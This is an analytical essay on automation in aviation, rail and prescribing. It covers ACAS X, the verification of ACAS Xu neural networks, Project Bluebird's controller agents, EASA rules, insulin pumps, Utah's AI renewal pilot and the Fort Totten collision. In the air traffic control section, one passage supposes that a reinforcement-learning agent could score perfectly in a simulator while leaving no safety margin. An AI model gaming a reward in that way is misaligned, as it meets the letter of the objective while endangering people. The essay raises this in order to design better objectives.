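In a made-up example of this choice in flight, a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 10. Based on imprecise sensor readings, there is a 70% probability that our aircraft is slightly above the other and a 30% probability that it is slightly below. Moving away from the other aircraft leaves a 0.2% chance of a near collision, and crossing its altitude leaves a 2% chance.

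| Choice | Cost if above (70%) | Cost if below (30%) | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 200 = 210 | 84 |
| Descend | 10 + 200 = 210 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 156 |
| No advisory yet | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Waiting is the best option because there is still time to issue an advisory once the positions are clearer. Climbing is the next best, ahead of descending. With less time left, waiting might carry a penalty of 300, and "climb" would be the right choice.

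The real table contains a similar delay when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and it isn't yet clear which will end up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay.

The ratio between the penalties largely determines when the system issues an advisory. In this example, an advisory is justified if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one in a thousand. If the designers doubled the penalty for an advisory, the system would issue fewer advisories and issue them later.

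ACAS X doesn't fit neatly into either of the categories used so far. People wrote the model and set the penalties, and a computer used them to calculate a table of decisions for every listed situation. The mathematics is the same as in much of reinforcement learning, but the calculation doesn't rely on trial and error. This makes the table easier to check than most learned models, though its advice can still be poor where the model is incomplete.

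### How much risk collision avoidance removes

Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it. If both have it and both crews respond, the factor is about 62, according to the survey by Sydney Katz and colleagues.

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared an early ACAS X with TCAS on simulated encounters. Of the near collisions that would have happened with no equipment, 9.0% still happened with TCAS and 4.8% with ACAS X, a reduction of about 46%. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall, but 38% more when aircraft were approaching parallel runways. This increase was due to distribution shift, even though the system had no learned decision logic, because the model used to compute its decision table did not include parallel approaches.

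These estimates come from people who helped to develop the systems, and they depend on models of how pilots behave. The accident record is consistent with the estimates. Between 1970 and 2025, jet traffic grew eightfold, while the risk of a mid-air collision per flight hour fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one in 650 million hours. At today's 75 million flight hours a year, that is about one collision every nine years. Better radar, transponders and procedures account for some of this improvement, so the record can't isolate the systems' effect.

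TCAS also does not issue resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where an instruction to descend could be fatal. The airliner that collided with an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025 was therefore too low for TCAS to give its crew instructions for avoiding the helicopter.

### A neural network in place of the table

The ACAS Xu table for turn advisories takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time variable. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

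These networks are unusual among learned models because the table gives the right answer for every situation it lists. It is harder to know whether the networks respond correctly in situations that fall between those listed. Developers had already run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out an error in a situation nobody tried.

Reluplex is a program that searches for such errors mathematically. Each network has 300 internal nodes, and each node outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger. If you knew which nodes were outputting zero, the network would reduce to linear equations. But there are 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, so no computer could go through them all. Reluplex starts with a trial solution that may break the rules of some nodes, repairs it step by step, and splits the problem into separate cases only when repairs don't work. To test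 a safety property, the user asks Reluplex to find an input that violates it. If the program proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

Guy Katz's team tested ten properties. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under specified conditions, and that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

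Other results were less tidy:

- The network for a previous "weak left" advisory should continue with "weak left" or give "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither, and so disagreed with the table. Simulations had also shown this error, and the team planned to retrain the network.
- One property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away.
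- Reluplex ran out of time on one property altogether, and on four of the networks for another.

The program also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs are not completely watertight.

A more important limitation is that these properties concern one output at a time. A network can give a reasonable answer every second and still steer the aircraft into a collision over a minute. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole sequences of outputs from the same networks, starting from near collisions and working backwards. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the network's advice instantly and another aircraft that flies straight. Even so, their search found near collisions, usually within a minute of computing time. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path, and the network turned it back.

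Simulation would rarely have found these cases. Among 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, roughly one in 21 million did. Bak and Tran proved safety for versions with rounded inputs, but only under narrower conditions. One proof covers an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner cruises. Another covers one pair of fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft itself and 185 for the other aircraft.

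The study shows that a network can pass a series of sensible checks and still not do the job it was built for. It does not establish whether the original table would have failed in the same encounters. The networks were also an early prototype, so the results are not evidence that aircraft in service are unsafe.

Researchers still use these networks to test verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 checks on them, each with a time limit of about two minutes. Some of the original checks took days. Verification has become faster, but a network of 300 nodes is tiny by the standards of current AI.

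Another approach is to expect errors and store the corrections. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compare a neural network's answers with a simplified collision-avoidance table. They put every wrong answer in a small backup table, which the system consults first. The network gets at least 97% of the entries right, and the combination gets all of them right. For turn advisories, the combination needs almost a thousand times less storage than the full table. The guarantee covers the listed situations but not the points between them, and the method can't correct a mistake in the table itself. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the table as a branching structure of yes-or-no tests instead of using a neural network. If that works well enough, there is little reason to use a learned model here.

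### Air traffic control

Before a flight, the airline files a plan with the route, speed and altitude. Software on the ground checks the format, works out which parts of the airspace the aircraft will cross and when, and sends the details to the controllers responsible. It follows written rules and normally acts without anyone checking each plan. Controllers, not the software, keep aircraft apart, but they depend on it, as the failure of the UK's system in August 2023 showed.

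Air traffic controllers still give pilots their instructions. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) states that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions, and that existing tools predict conflicts without suggesting how to resolve them. The second claim is slightly too strong, since software at some busy airports proposes a landing order. The modernisation plan that the FAA announced in May 2025 is largely about replacing old radars, radios and communication lines rather than automation.

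Project Bluebird is one of the more realistic attempts to automate air traffic control. NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, works on it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project's researchers built a simulation of UK airspace and adapted the exams from NATS's five-month basic course for trainees. Instructors watch a software agent handle three half-hour exercises that its developers haven't seen, and an assessor then grades each competency.

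Hawk follows rules that its developers drew up from expert interviews and training materials, while Falcon uses an optimisation method to search for efficient flight paths. Neither of these agents, the only ones examined so far, is a learned model. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed), and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. After changes to its rules, Hawk passed coordination, planning and controlling in August 2025 but failed safety again.

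Neither agent let two simulated aircraft get too close, but both failed because the college's standard is stricter. A controller must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and must also give instructions that will keep them apart without further communication. Suppose an agent predicts that a climbing aircraft will pass seven miles behind another. The prediction may well be right, but a stronger wind or a slow pilot could bring the aircraft too close. A trainee would learn to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two had passed. One assessment of Hawk recorded six failures to ensure separation in this way, although the aircraft always stayed apart.

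Reinforcement learning would have the same problem. If developers rewarded an agent only for keeping aircraft apart in a simulator, it could get a perfect score while leaving no margin for surprises. Carvell and colleagues plan to turn the instructors' comments into numerical objectives that capture the stricter standard. They also argue that much academic research on learned controllers has simplified the task so heavily that readers can infer little about real airspace from the results.

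Bluebird's exams leave out radio communication and human factors. The instructors' grades are only moderately consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) lists a live shadow trial as one of the project's aims. The agent would receive real traffic data, but its instructions would not reach any aircraft.

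### One failure in a billion hours

To certify an airliner, a manufacturer has to consider how each system could fail and how bad the result would be. Regulators require failures with worse results to be less likely.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
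| Major | Much more work, discomfort, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

Regulators derived the last figure from past accident rates. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

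As with the strictest railway systems, testing alone can't show that software meets such a figure. Regulators therefore ask for a controlled development process rather than a failure probability for the code. The process, set out in the industry standard DO-178C, ties the code to written requirements, as on the railway, and is stricter where a failure would be more severe. At level A, the tests must also show that every condition in the code can independently change the outcome of the decision it belongs to.

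Learned models fit this process as badly as they fit the railway's, because nobody can trace their fitted numbers to written requirements. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is also almost useless, because the program that runs a neural network is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition. A single picture runs nearly all of that code but shows very little about how the network will handle the next picture. The ACAS Xu networks are a rare exception, because the table they imitate can serve as a complete specification. A network that has to recognise a runway in a picture has no such table.

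Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have reconciled learned models with the existing process up to level C for a few applications, including one that recognises runway signs. The standard methods are not enough for levels A and B.

### Europe's draft rules for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing additional rules to fill this gap. It classifies AI mainly by the role left to people. Level 0 covers background analysis with no link to a decision, and the other levels roughly match the grades of authority used for Utah's prescribing programs.

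| EASA level | What the AI does | Closest grade of authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person gather information or decide | Advice |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Default, or an action that a person can counter |
| 3 | Runs an operation with little or no human intervention at the time | Action |

A tool's level doesn't determine how severe a failure would be. A Level 1 tool that shows a pilot where the runway is would need very different evidence from one that suggests a radio frequency. EASA (2026) says the amount of evidence should depend on both the risk and how much people rely on the output, and warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself.

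EASA published its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, in March 2024. The guidance introduces "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the data, the training process and the finished model. Developers have to show, for instance, that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. The document is not binding, but EASA can apply parts of it to individual certification projects. It also notes that some companies are moving back towards AI based on written knowledge because of high safety standards.

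Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026. It adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August.

EASA is developing the formal rules separately. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, also calls for general guidance on how to comply, followed by changes to the rules of each field, from aircraft design to air traffic control.

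In September 2026, EASA still presented both the notice and Issue 03 as proposals. A company that wanted to have a learned model control a function whose failure would be catastrophic would therefore have draft guidance but no established route to approval.

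## What automated systems decide in prescribing

Learned models have come closer to real authority in prescribing than in rail or aviation, as Utah's prescription renewal program shows. But most prescribing software is older and simpler. It only advises, either by warning doctors about dangerous orders or by calculating which patients should get a drug. The main exception is the insulin pump that sets the dose itself.

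### Checking an order

In most hospitals, doctors order drugs through computerized order entry, choosing the name, dose, route and frequency on a screen. This prevents some errors by itself, because nobody has to read handwriting and an order can't be submitted without a dose. It also allows automatic checks by clinical decision support, software that compares each order with the patient's record and with a database of rules that pharmacists and doctors maintain.

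Suppose a patient takes simvastatin for cholesterol and a doctor orders the antibiotic clarithromycin. The antibiotic blocks the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and can destroy muscle tissue. The rule that catches this is short:

IF the new order is clarithromycin AND the patient's current medicines include simvastatin, THEN show a severe warning.

Other rules check the dose against a maximum, or the drug against the patient's allergies and kidney function. An alert can appear only if the relevant fact is in the record. If another clinic prescribed the simvastatin and nobody entered it, the doctor sees no alert.

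Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998) measured the effects of computerized order entry at a Boston hospital in *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry and a Team Intervention on Prevention of Serious Medication Errors*. Serious errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. Preventable injuries from medication fell by only 17%, which could have been due to chance. Nuckols and colleagues (2014) pooled later hospital studies and found that order entry was associated with about half as many medication errors and preventable injuries. Most of those studies compared a hospital before and after installation, so other improvements may account for part of the difference.

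Installing an order-entry system can also do harm. At a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, Han and colleagues (2005) found that the death rate among children transferred from elsewhere rose from 2.8% to 6.6% after the hospital introduced computerized order entry. Staff could no longer order drugs before the child arrived, and typing orders took nurses and doctors away from the bedside. A Seattle children's hospital installed the same software and had no such rise, so the increase was probably due more to how the Pittsburgh hospital introduced the software than to the software itself.

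Prescribers override most drug interaction alerts, and one response is to make the alerts harder to override. Strom and colleagues (2010) tried this in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia. When a clinician ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that makes its effect dangerously strong, the software blocked the order almost completely. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of alerts in the group with this block, compared with 14% in the group without it. But the block delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

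### Calculating who is offered a drug

Doctors use a risk calculator before anyone has chosen a drug. It estimates a patient's probability of an event, such as a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and a guideline recommends treatment above a cut-off. In England, doctors use QRISK3 for this, and the guideline recommends offering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when the result is 10% or more.

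Calculators of this kind usually have the form

risk = 1 − S^exp(score)

where S is the probability that a person with a score of zero gets through ten years without the event. The score adds up points for age, blood pressure, smoking and so on. With made-up figures, if S is 0.95 and exp(score) is 2.5, the risk is 1 − 0.95^2.5, or about 12%, and the patient qualifies for a statin. If the same patient's exp(score) were 2, the risk would be 9.75% and she would fall just short.

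QRISK3 is a learned model in the sense used here, because researchers fitted its points to the records of almost eight million patients. It is unusually readable for a learned model, since a doctor can see how much smoking adds to the result. The 10% cut-off is a written rule that reflects a judgement about how many people should take a daily tablet to prevent one heart attack.

The calculator only advises, but the choice of formula affects millions of people. The American Heart Association published new equations, called PREVENT, in 2023. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) estimated that replacing the older American equations while keeping the same cut-offs would leave 14.3 million fewer adults taking or eligible for statins, and would lead to about 107,000 additional heart attacks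 and strokes over ten years. This doesn't show that the new equations are worse, because the old ones overestimated risk and the cut-offs were chosen with them in mind. But with so many people affected, an error in such a formula, or in the software that runs it, as happened with QRISK2, can reach many patients before any doctor notices.

### Insulin every five minutes

In closed-loop insulin delivery, software adjusts the dose continuously, without anyone approving each change. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and have to take it. If they get too little, glucose builds up and damages blood vessels over the years, and a complete lack can be fatal within days. Too much can cause a seizure or unconsciousness within hours.

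Control-IQ, a widely used program for insulin pumps, repeats the following loop.

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and sends the reading to the pump.
2. The program predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, using recent readings and the insulin that is still working in the body.
3. It sets the dose according to the prediction.
4. It applies limits to the dose and waits for the next reading.

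| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the patient's programmed rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Increases it, and can add a correction dose |

The correction dose aims for 110 mg/dL, but the pump delivers only 60% of the calculated amount, at most once an hour. If predicted glucose is 230 and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40, the full correction is (230 − 110) / 40 = 3 units, and the pump gives 1.8. This caution makes sense because insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and can't be removed once delivered. The loop is only partly closed because the patient still has to enter meals into the pump.

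If the pump loses the sensor signal for more than 20 minutes, it returns to the programmed background rate, a moderate dose that a clinician and the patient agreed on in advance. It keeps delivering because stopping would also be dangerous. The pump does not switch to this rate if the sensor keeps transmitting wrong numbers.

The main trial of Control-IQ was iDCL, reported by Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. It assigned 112 people to the closed loop and 56 to a pump and sensor without it, for six months. Because both groups had the same kinds of hardware, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the software. The trial measured time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the other.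 After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 also fell by about 13 minutes a day, so the improvement did not come from just giving more insulin.

Nobody in either group had severe low glucose. One closed-loop patient developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin, after the insulin tubing failed. Zero severe lows in 56 patient-years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per 100 patient-years, so the trial provides much better evidence about everyday glucose control than about rare emergencies.

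Newer trials found similar gains in other groups. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva et al., 2025) followed 319 people for 13 weeks. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automated delivery and from 51% to 52% without it. Another system, the "bionic pancreas", starts from body weight alone and adapts its doses to each user. In its 2022 trial, it also improved time in range by 11 percentage points. Severe lows were more frequent in the bionic pancreas group, at 17.7 per 100 patient-years compared with 10.8, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

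Closed-loop pumps directly control the dose of a dangerous drug, and randomised trials have found that patients do better with them. But their job is narrow, and they measure the result of each dose within the hour. A program that renews a blood-pressure prescription for 90 days gets no such feedback.

### How Utah's renewal program works

Doctronic's program currently has less authority than an insulin pump but covers far more drugs. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, describes the process.

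1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the name, drug and dose.
2. The program queries Surescripts, a national network for prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician.
3. The chatbot asks whether the medicine works and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
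4. The program applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it back for review. At launch, the company charged $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

The program can't start a medicine or change a dose, and it can't renew controlled substances, such as opioids. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list of drugs it can renew also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Counts of the drugs on the list range from 190 to 192. Many are mild, such as vitamins and hay-fever tablets, but others are not, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, several antidepressants,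 and the steroid prednisone.

The laboratory exclusion is looser than it sounds. The list in the agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests. In the memorandum, the office itself proposed that the program should release blood thinners only with current laboratory values on file. It also wanted:

- questions about bleeding, falls in brain function and planned surgery before each renewal of a blood thinner, with any "yes" going to a physician
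- a first supply of only 30 days for these drugs, and a physician visit at about day 90
- a ban on automatic renewal of short, tapering courses of steroids
- a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

These proposals would constrain a learned model with written rules where its mistakes could do the most harm. They came four months after launch, in response to criticism from the state's pharmacy and medical boards, so the original review had evidently not settled the matter.

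The agreement puts numbers on the three phases of supervision.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

These original numbers date from before the state began counting by group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which the company would check only 10% of cases, a much weaker safeguard than the full review in the agreement.

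The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the program, but sets no score required to move to the next phase. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the program must first demonstrate "consistent safety". Without a threshold like Nolla's 95%, the decision to move on depends heavily on the regulator's judgement.

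Responsibility for mistakes was also unclear. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the program, but its terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The policy office asked the company to remove the first clause and exempt renewals from the cap. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, later listed changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. The state has also promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the program's renewals.

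### The first five months

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The program's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The test of a matching plan was probably lenient, since nearly a fifth of the diagnoses differed. The study also covered urgent care, which is different from deciding whether somebody should stay on a medicine for years.

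In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory work. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

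Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Program recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
| Program recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| Program recommends renewal, neither physician agrees | 22 |
| Program escalates, physician agrees | 193 |
| Program escalates, physician finds it too cautious | 87 |

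The 97% figure overstates how often physicians agreed with the program, and 91% is the better figure to use. A second physician reviewed a renewal only if the first had doubts, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 cases that the first one approved, they would probably have questioned some of them.

Even that number has weaknesses. It comes from a small sample and the company's own physicians, and it reflects only the information the program had gathered. It is also unclear how much 250 reviewed cases could prove about rare, serious errors. According to the state's presentation, reviewers agreed with the program about as often as they agreed with each other. If outside reviewers confirm this, much of the 9% may be ordinary disagreement between doctors.

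At about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic had itself rated the disagreements for risk, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

Agreement with physicians does not show that patients benefit, and at three months the office had no robust evidence that they did. The case for the pilot is that people who run out of tablets often stop taking them. The policy memorandum cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. Faster renewals could plausibly help some of these patients, but the pilot would have to show that they take their medicines more regularly as a result.

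### The medical board, the state and the FDA

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked Utah to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board's head, Alan Smith, told AP that he and his colleagues had found out from the news. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to check whether the dose still suits the patient, whether side effects have appeared, and whether the medicine still works. AP also reported that the five specialists who oversee the program are AI experts and that none is a doctor.

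The state replied the next day that practising medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their changes. It refused the suspension but invited the board to examine the data. It also complained that the members should have agreed their letter in a public meeting. That may be correct, but it doesn't affect whether the program is safe.

The board's complaint about consultation seems justified. Its clinical objection is harder to judge, because doctors' offices also approve many renewals with little individual review. A fair assessment would compare automated renewal with what happens to these requests today, but nobody has measured that in Utah.

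The dispute has already changed the scheme. Utah has set up a joint working group with the board and started an independent evaluation, which critics had said in March was missing. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and that a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews of the company's acne prescriptions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees software that directly affects medical decisions, has not intervened in Doctronic's program. States license the people who practise medicine, and Doctronic's executives say their program belongs to the practice of medicine. They would not tell the Associated Press (AP) whether they had asked the FDA for permission. In January, the agency declined to comment, saying that the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's. By July, it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene,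 according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This leaves Utah's own review as the main government check, and does not mean that the FDA has found the program safe.

Doctronic told AP in the summer that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but in October physicians were still approving each one. The original agreement ran for 12 months from late October 2025 and could be extended once by up to a year. In early November 2026, HealthDay reported that Utah had kept the program. By then the state had also approved a second renewal service, from August AI. According to Holland & Knight, this service too handles only existing prescriptions for non-controlled medicines, starts with physician review, and screens patients for suicidal thoughts.

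### Tests of language models on medicines

Independent studies give a better idea of how often language models make serious mistakes with treatment, although none tested Doctronic's program. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Experts had rated thousands of possible actions, including prescriptions, tests and referrals, by how much they would help or harm the patient. The worst model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in about 22% of cases. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. The best models scored almost 10 percentage points higher on safety than the generalist physicians who took the same test.

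The gap between the best and worst models matters for regulation because the term "AI chatbot" covers both. The high share of omissions also matters, because a physician who reviews a recommendation can see a wrong drug on the screen but may not notice a missing question.

When an automated system checks existing prescriptions, noticing that something is wrong can be easier than identifying every problem and the right response. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), Normand and colleagues ran a language-model system on English patient records, and a clinician assessed its output for 277 patients. The system flagged a problem in every patient who had one, and in about 17% of those who didn't. But it identified all the problems and the right response to them in only 47% of patients. Its failures came less often from gaps in pharmacological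 knowledge than from applying a standard guideline without allowing for the patient's circumstances, or from giving definite answers when the record was ambiguous. For example, advice to stop a drug can be correct in general but wrong for a dying patient who takes it for comfort.

Language models may do better as a second check alongside a pharmacist. *Large Language Model as Clinical Decision Support System Augments Medication Safety in 16 Clinical Specialties* (Ong et al., 2025) compared pharmacists working with and without a model on 91 prescribing errors in made-up cases from 16 specialties. For errors that could cause serious harm, pharmacists with the model were about one and a half times as accurate as pharmacists alone. Pharmacists with the model still got only 61% of all the scenarios right, so either the cases were hard or the combination still misses many errors.

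The largest test in ordinary care took place at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits. OpenAI supplied the model, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. The tool ran in the background and warned clinicians when a diagnosis or treatment looked wrong, but clinicians made every decision. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients were about as likely to report afterwards that they did not feel better whether or not their clinician had the tool.

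## Acting on false information

An automated system can follow its rules exactly and still cause harm if one of its inputs is wrong. Fail-safe design puts equipment into a safe state when it detects a fault, such as a cut cable. An input that is wrong but looks valid does not trigger this response, because the equipment detects no fault. Railway engineers call a signalling failure that leaves trains in danger a wrong-side failure.

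The train, aircraft and insulin systems in this section are rule-based. The medical examples also include learned models, which can go wrong in the same way when nobody collected an important fact.

### The train that disappeared at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station in Washington. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the collision to a track circuit that showed an empty track while a train was standing on it.

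Metrorail's track circuits use a coded audio signal, and a relay indicates that the track is empty as long as a receiver picks up that signal from the rails. At Fort Totten, the transmitter's amplifier also produced an unwanted oscillation, which reached the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails. It resembled the real signal closely enough to keep the relay energised, indicating an empty track, whether or not a train was there.

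On 17 June, a crew replaced a trackside component with one from another manufacturer. The relay would not pick up reliably until the crew raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, which was well within the equipment's specification. The extra power also strengthened the oscillation, and from then on the circuit missed almost every train.

For five days this did no harm. The equipment sends speed commands only where it detects a train, and a train without a command defaults to 0 mph. Each undetected train therefore slowed but had enough momentum to coast into the next section, where the system detected it again.

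On 22 June, train 214 was close behind another train in heavy traffic. Its operator was driving manually and entered the faulty section at about 25 mph, although his speed command allowed 45. The safe default then brought the train to a complete stop inside the section, where the system couldn't detect it.

Train 112 was following under automatic control. The recorded data give the sequence:

- At 4:56:41 pm, its speed command dropped from 55 mph to 0, because the system still detected train 214 ahead.
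- At 4:57:20, after train 214 had disappeared from the system, the command returned to 55 mph and train 112 accelerated.
- At 4:58:08, the track lost power as a result of the collision.

That left 48 seconds, and a curve and a fence hid the stationary train for part of that time. The operator of train 112 applied the emergency brake too late. A command of 55 mph would have been correct if the track had been empty.

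### The test that nobody used

Metrorail had come close to the same accident four years earlier. In June 2005, a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect a stopped train, and the train behind it kept receiving speed commands. The second train's operator saw the danger and stopped about 50 feet short of the first. The circuit then failed to detect the second train too, and the operator of a third stopped about 20 feet short of it.

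Engineers replaced the whole circuit without finding a definite cause. When investigators tested the old parts in 2009, they found a similar oscillation. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

The engineers did learn that a faulty circuit could detect trains at its ends but miss them in the middle. Technicians test a circuit by connecting the rails with a shunt, a small resistance that imitates a train. The standard procedure required a shunt only near the transmitter, so this test could miss the fault. In June 2005, WMATA issued a bulletin requiring a second shunt in the middle. But in a letter to WMATA, NTSB (2010) reported that none of the five technicians and one supervisor investigators interviewed knew about the bulletin.

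After the collision, investigators tried the test at Fort Totten. The circuit detected a shunt near the transmitter, so it would have passed the standard test, but it failed to detect a shunt in the middle of the circuit. The crew leader who installed the new component said that she had tested three points and that all three had worked, but the NTSB doubted that any of them was in the middle.

WMATA also had software that could have found the fault by searching recorded data for movements that no train could make. A four-car train needs at least three seconds to leave one section after entering the next, so a section that clears sooner has probably stopped detecting a train. The engineers recommended running the search every month, but a WMATA superintendent later found no record that anybody had done so.

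The control centre's computers raised alarms about the circuit, but they raised about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the system, or one every 76 seconds, and classed them as minor. The software cleared each message without anyone having to respond. The installation crew had also reported that the circuit was flickering between occupied and vacant, and the maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the collision.

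The NTSB named both the faulty circuit and WMATA's failure to adopt the better test as probable causes. The second is probably the more useful lesson. Designers can't foresee every stray signal, and a 1980 study of possible collision causes had left out failures of train-control components. By 2009, though, WMATA knew that circuits could fail in this way and had a cheap method of finding them. When technicians checked 1,482 circuits after the accident, they found that 82 had oscillation in both the transmitter and the receiver, and eight of those needed correction.

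### One sensor on the 737 MAX

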